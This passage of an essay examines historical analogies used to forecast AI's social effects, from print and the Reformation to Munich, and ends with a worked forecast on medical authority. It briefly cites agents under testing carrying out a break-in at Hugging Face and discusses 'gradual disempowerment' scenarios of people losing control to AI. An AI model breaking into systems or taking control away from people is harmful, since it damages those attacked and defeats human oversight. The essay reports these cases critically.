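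Wikipedia's losses are smaller and harder to attribute. The number of active editors on its English edition peaked in 2007, long before chatbots. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views over several recent months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It calculated this figure after improving its detection of automated visitors that pass for people. The foundation attributed the decline to AI answers in search results and younger people's preference for video, but could not separate their effects.

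*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compares articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that did not. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more readers and edits after ChatGPT's release than the others. AI has therefore drawn some people away from Wikipedia, although this method cannot show how many across the whole encyclopedia.

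News publishers had already lost their classified advertising to websites such as craigslist, and later lost many visitors when social networks promoted fewer news links. AI now also affects the readers they get from search. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source named in the summary in 1% of the searches that had one. The summaries probably do not explain the whole difference, because Google may choose to show them for searches that a short answer can satisfy. The figures also cover all websites, not only news.

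The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported in *Trends and Predictions 2026* that Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. That figure concerns publishers directly, but it has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to Google's AI summaries. Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024 and in several European countries in March 2025, so a researcher could compare publishers in countries that got them earlier and later.

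### Is a lost visitor a loss of authority?

These intermediaries have lost visitors, and at Stack Overflow and Wikipedia there is good evidence that AI caused part of the loss. The analogy with the Church also predicts a loss of authority, since cities that joined the Reformation stopped accepting the Church's right to decide what was true and appointed different clergy. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer instead of a Wikipedia article has not necessarily rejected Wikipedia's authority. The answer may be based on that article, because developers train their models on Wikipedia.

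Publishers and volunteer editors have clearly lost some control over how their work reaches people. They no longer decide what appears beside it, whether the reader sees their name, or whether to ask the reader for a subscription or a donation. That control has passed to a few large companies, so even if the old intermediaries lose their authority, the result might be more centralised than the system they ran.

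The data fit the weak form of the prediction, that AI takes part of the audience, but are not yet enough to test the strong form, that older sources lose their authority. Testing that would require measuring what people do when a chatbot contradicts a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a professional body, which visit counts cannot show, however exact they become. Researchers could give the same conflicting answers to a representative sample every year and record which source people act on and whether they check. A steady move towards the chatbot, especially on questions where the older source was right, would be a loss of authority of the kind the Church suffered. Courts, schools and publishers also have written rules about which sources they accept, and a change in those rules would be stronger evidence than a fall in page views.

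## What harm can these analogies do, and what reduces it?

A bad comparison with the past does harm mainly when somebody acts on it. The best-documented examples come from foreign policy, where leaders have gone to war with a precedent in mind.

### Munich and Vietnam

While President Lyndon Johnson was considering a massive intervention in Vietnam, he wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and World War II began the following year. Johnson's old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich. Johnson sent troops anyway, and the United States lost the war.

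*Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains how a historical analogy affects a decision. A leader who sees a crisis as another Munich assumes that the stakes are enormous, that compromise is immoral and that force will work, before looking closely at the country in question. The belief that force will work depends on the untestable claim that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938.

Khong argued in *Analogies at War* (1992) that leaders use analogies to decide what to do as well as to justify their decisions. Johnson's note supports this because he wrote it for himself. But it isn't proof, since a president who has already decided may also look for a precedent to reassure himself. Khong adds that historical analogies have generally led policymakers astray. That may be too harsh, because scholars have more reason to study the thinking behind a lost war than behind a crisis that ended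 quietly.

Living through the precedent does not reliably prevent harm either, although it was associated with better forecasts in Green and Armstrong's experiment. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* notes that Anthony Eden had experienced the Munich period first-hand when he confronted Egypt's leader Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1956. Eden's invasion of Egypt ended in a humiliating withdrawal.

### How far do comparisons move opinion?

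The Strategist also reports a study in which appeals to historical analogy moved public opinion in favour of a foreign policy by about 7%. Effects on people's predictions seem to be smaller. In a series of experiments on political events, the precedent changed predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. Some of these experiments contrasted the harsh Treaty of Versailles with the conciliatory Munich Agreement. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations among people who knew relatively little about the current event. Analogies may therefore have a larger effect on predictions about AI, because nobody knows much about its long-term social effects.

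A single word can also influence which policies people prefer. In a 2011 study, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured tougher law enforcement, while those who read it described as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. Most people in the "virus" group still preferred law enforcement.

Two experiments have varied how they described AI to participants. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), participants planned a trip with a conversational system after receiving one of four metaphors for it, or none. The metaphors suggested high or low warmth and high or low competence. They affected how participants judged the system, although every participant was actually talking to a human.

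Wording had much less effect on opinions about AI in general. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked American adults about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages on language models or recommendation systems. One version used human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other described the same facts in mechanical terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". With both technologies combined, the evidence from the 815 people left after exclusions favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

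A separate group of 97 participants read articles warning of AI's dangers and came away with a worse view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if this group's view of AI's social effect had changed than if it had not. One of the warnings compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, but the experiment can't show how much that comparison contributed. Hou and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, so repeated exposure to human terms could still matter. Their results suggest that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its verbs, and a historical analogy usually makes a claim about what is at stake.

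### A borrowed timetable

Forecasters who use a precedent often adopt its timetable too, as Narayanan did with electrification and Dewar with printing. Newspapers and people who work alone felt the effects of new technology much sooner than a slow timetable would predict, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves exempt deliberate misuse from theirs. A slow timetable can therefore be falsely reassuring, since it suggests that institutions will have time to adapt.

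The effects of printing also came at different times. Reinhold's astronomical tables appeared a century after Gutenberg began printing, but one of the most harmful books of the age appeared after only 37 years. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual for finding and convicting witches. Nuremberg's city council was consulting it by 1489. Many of the largest persecutions came between the 1560s and the early 1630s, so an observer in 1550 who used the first century of print as a guide would not have foreseen them.

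### Benefits remembered and costs forgotten

Popular accounts credit the press with the Reformation and modern science, but they rarely mention witch-hunting. Belief in witchcraft was centuries old, and authorities were fairly tolerant of suspected witches for most of the Middle Ages. The historian Brian Levack estimates that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and that about 45,000 of them died.

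Theologians had begun to describe witches as members of a satanic conspiracy before Kramer wrote, but few people outside their circle knew the theory. The *Malleus* explained it and told magistrates how to apply it. Kramer urged them to use torture and to accept hearsay, which courts did not normally allow. Printers had issued 13 more editions by 1520. The readers were among the best-educated people in Europe, so wider access to books spread this error to the people who had the power to act on it.

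How much the press contributed is harder to measure. In a sociological study of 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, a city's odds of holding its first witch trial in a given year were about 30% higher when printers had issued 2.8 editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years than when they had issued the average of 1.1. But the number of recent editions was the same for every city in any one year, so the difference could reflect something else that changed at the same time. Cities closer to the places that printed the book were no more likely to hold trials. The evidence that cities followed their neighbours is stronger, since they were more likely to begin trials when others nearby had recently held them.

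Written records provide some of the missing evidence. In the early 1580s the authorities in Trier explicitly used the *Malleus* to justify witch trials. The evidence as a whole supports the modest claim that printing helped a dangerous doctrine reach officials who then copied one another.

Forgetting costs such as the magistrates' execution of women in Trier makes past upheavals look safer than they were. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, warns of survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected themselves after technological shocks, but this does not guarantee that they will do so again. Makrehchi's list of seven upheavals that institutions eventually absorbed is open to the same objection.

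### An air of inevitability

Comparing AI with the press can also make AI's effects seem settled, because the effects of the press already are. Jedlička finds a similar fault in recent scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI systems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario uses the image of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, but people, unlike frogs, can organise. Jedlička objects that in her scenario, and in a similar one by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of control speeds up the next and almost nothing slows the process.

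His own examples are people who resisted. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also points out that institutions differ between countries, so the same technology can spread at different speeds and under different rules. The whole world is therefore unlikely to react in the same way.

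These examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it works. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He selected episodes in which people fought back, so the list can't show how often they do. He treats historical analogies mainly as a way to notice possibilities that a forecaster has missed, and a few cases are enough for that.

Saying that AI's effects are inevitable can help bring them about. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who think they cannot influence AI have little reason to try. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before any exists. They might halt its development, and the forecast that alarmed them would then be wrong.

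### Rules made for something else

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity. He argues that such comparisons influence every stage of policy, from what inventors try to build and which dangers scholars study to which problems reach lawmakers and how judges read the law.

Computer security provides one of his clearest cases. Publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, who can then repair it. Some people therefore argue for releasing AI models openly, even ones that criminals could misuse. But a society can't fix people's trust in a familiar voice the way a company fixes a program. Releasing the models might therefore help attackers more than defenders, and applying the software rule to them could do harm.

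Product safety is another popular model. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation cites calls for "a Food and Drug Administration for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Maas points out that product rules may miss dangers that arise during development. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such danger, because the agents responsible were undergoing a test. Approval required only before sale would have come too late.

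Once lawmakers write a category into law, it is hard to correct if it fits poorly. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them into orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that took too little account of how fast computers were improving. Maas calls this governance misspecification, meaning that what a rule names no longer matches its purpose.

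### Precedents that suit the speaker

People often choose the analogy that helps their own side. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare the programs to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A court that accepts the collage comparison would find that copying took place, while under the inspector comparison the developers may owe nothing. Some defenders of the inspector comparison argue that it is also more accurate technically, because the models don't store compressed copies.

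Social media platforms have likewise resisted being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies", since the label can determine which regulations apply. Johnson's generation took the Munich analogy as a reason to stand up to aggressors, but Vladimir Putin has used it to justify his aggression against Ukraine.

A speaker who stands to gain from a comparison may still be right, but the interest is a reason to ask two questions. One is what precedent the other side would choose, and the other is whether the speaker would still accept the comparison if it led to a less convenient conclusion.

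### Why not do without analogies?

Khong recommends making decisions without the Munich analogy, using the facts of the case, clear strategic principles and the relevant law. The main objection is that people who give up an explicit analogy may still rely on one they haven't noticed.

In the early 1950s, official Soviet campaigns condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and philosophers rejected the comparison between human beings and machines. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as "tools to think with", so the ban did not produce a neutral view of them. Research shifted towards managing large complex systems instead of building machines that think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987.

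Words that people no longer notice as comparisons can have similar effects. The American military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of war, like land, sea, air and space. Maas connects this with a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Definitions aren't neutral either. AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by how closely it matches human performance, which may direct their attention to future threats.

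People also find it hard to describe their views of a system as complicated as AI, so *From tools to thieves* (2025) studies the metaphors they use for it. The objection is therefore sound, but Hou's results suggest that a hidden comparison may have little immediate effect on readers' opinions. It is more dangerous in laws and budgets, where a category can determine which agency is in charge. Critics can at least check an analogy that is explicit.

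### A procedure

Maas suggests asking which features of AI a metaphor emphasises, which it hides and what other metaphors would fit. Jedlička identifies social mechanisms that could redirect a forecast but acknowledges that he does not develop them into a systematic method. The steps below combine their advice with Bartha's two requirements for a good analogy and the conditions under which printing had its effects.

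1. State the claim, with a place, a measure and a date.
2. Name the mechanism that produced the past effect.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
4. Look for cases where the technology arrived and the effect did not.
5. List the disanalogies between the old technology and the new one.
6. Try a second precedent, preferably one that an opponent would choose.
7. Write down what would refute the forecast.

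A forecaster can still skew the procedure towards a preferred answer, for instance by leaving out an inconvenient condition. Writing down the result of each step before starting the next helps, as does letting someone who disagrees with the forecaster choose the second precedent.

### The Church and the chatbot

Suppose someone argues that print broke the Church's hold on doctrine, so AI will disperse authority over knowledge.

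Both halves of the claim are too loose. Where the Reformation succeeded, rulers and city councils established new churches, and from 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let princes in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Authority passed from one body to several, and print did not leave believers free to settle doctrine for themselves. "Knowledge" also needs to be narrowed to one field, and medicine is suitable because it has recognised authorities, such as health agencies and professional bodies, and because people act on the answers. The date can't come from print, because adding the interval between Gutenberg's first printing and Luther's theses to the date of ChatGPT's release gives 2089, too late to be useful to anyone deciding now. A ten-year forecast is easier to check: by the end of 2036, American adults will follow medical advice from more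 independent authorities than they do today.

The mechanism in Rubin's account was the fast copying of pamphlets. AI can't repeat that change because copying was already almost free, but it does make it cheaper to compose an answer to one patient's question. A group that rejects official medicine could adapt a model to its own doctrine and answer thousands of people a day. The forecast now covers only models that independent groups run, because a chatbot that only repeats official guidance would disperse nothing.

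Luther's supporters also needed printers beyond the Church's reach and officials willing to put the new doctrine into practice. Models that anyone can download largely meet the first condition. The second is much harder to meet in medicine, because pharmacists, hospitals and insurers generally require a decision by a licensed professional. The forecast therefore applies only to choices people can make without a professional's decision, such as what to eat, which supplements to take and whether to see a doctor.

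The search for counterexamples turns up Cologne and Korea, which had printing early but no such break with authority. The *Malleus* is a more awkward case, because it spread one theory of witchcraft among both Catholic and Protestant magistrates. Print could make educated opinion more uniform when officials found a doctrine useful. Health agencies might do something similar with AI by supplying their guidance to the most popular chatbots, and more people than ever would then hear the official answer. The forecast therefore can't assume that most people will use independent models, and it depends on American law continuing to let people run them.

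Two differences further weaken the analogy between Luther's readers and patients who use chatbots. Luther's readers could form a movement around a shared text, but chatbots give varying answers, so patients may have nothing in common to organize around unless a group gives all its members the same model. The best models are also concentrated in a few large companies, so a patient who stops listening to her doctor is more likely to turn to one of them than to a rival school of medicine. Authority would then shift to those companies rather than spread among many sources.

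A sceptic might choose the web as the second precedent. Anyone can publish a website, but most people came to use only a few. If AI follows the same course, there will be many independent medical models and few people will use them. Print and the web both suggest that new suppliers appear when entering a market is cheap, but they differ in how large an audience those suppliers won. The web is more recent and, like AI, involves software that large companies distribute, so it deserves more weight here.

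The remaining forecast is much narrower than the original claim. If American law still lets people run open models, by the end of 2036 a small minority of American adults will regularly follow health advice from independent models on choices that don't need a professional's approval. Most others who consult AI about their health will use the products of a few companies, which is close to the opposite of dispersal.

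The last step is to decide what would count against the forecast, and Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, offers a useful model. Hua uses earlier changes in how people write, such as the move from handwriting to typewriters, to forecast that typing will stop being the default way of producing text in office work. The three scenarios run from 2028 to 2060, a range so wide that the forecast would be hard to refute on dates alone. Hua therefore also names findings in 2028, 2030 and 2035 that would weaken the thesis.

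For the medical forecast, researchers could ask a representative sample every year which AI system they last consulted about their health, who runs it and whether they followed its advice. "A small minority" needs a numerical range, such as 2% to 15% of adults. A figure below 2% in 2036 would mean that authority had dispersed less than forecast, and a figure above 15% would mean that it had dispersed more. The claim about concentration would fail if the five largest companies handled less than half of the health questions people ask AI. These thresholds can't be derived from the history of print or the web, so a forecaster should set them after the first survey and not change them later.

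The forecaster should also record in advance which events would void the forecast rather than refute it. If Congress banned independent medical models in 2031, perhaps because forecasts like this one had alarmed its members, the forecast's condition about American law would no longer hold and the later surveys could not test the claim. Without a written record, the forecaster could use almost any new regulation as an excuse for being wrong.
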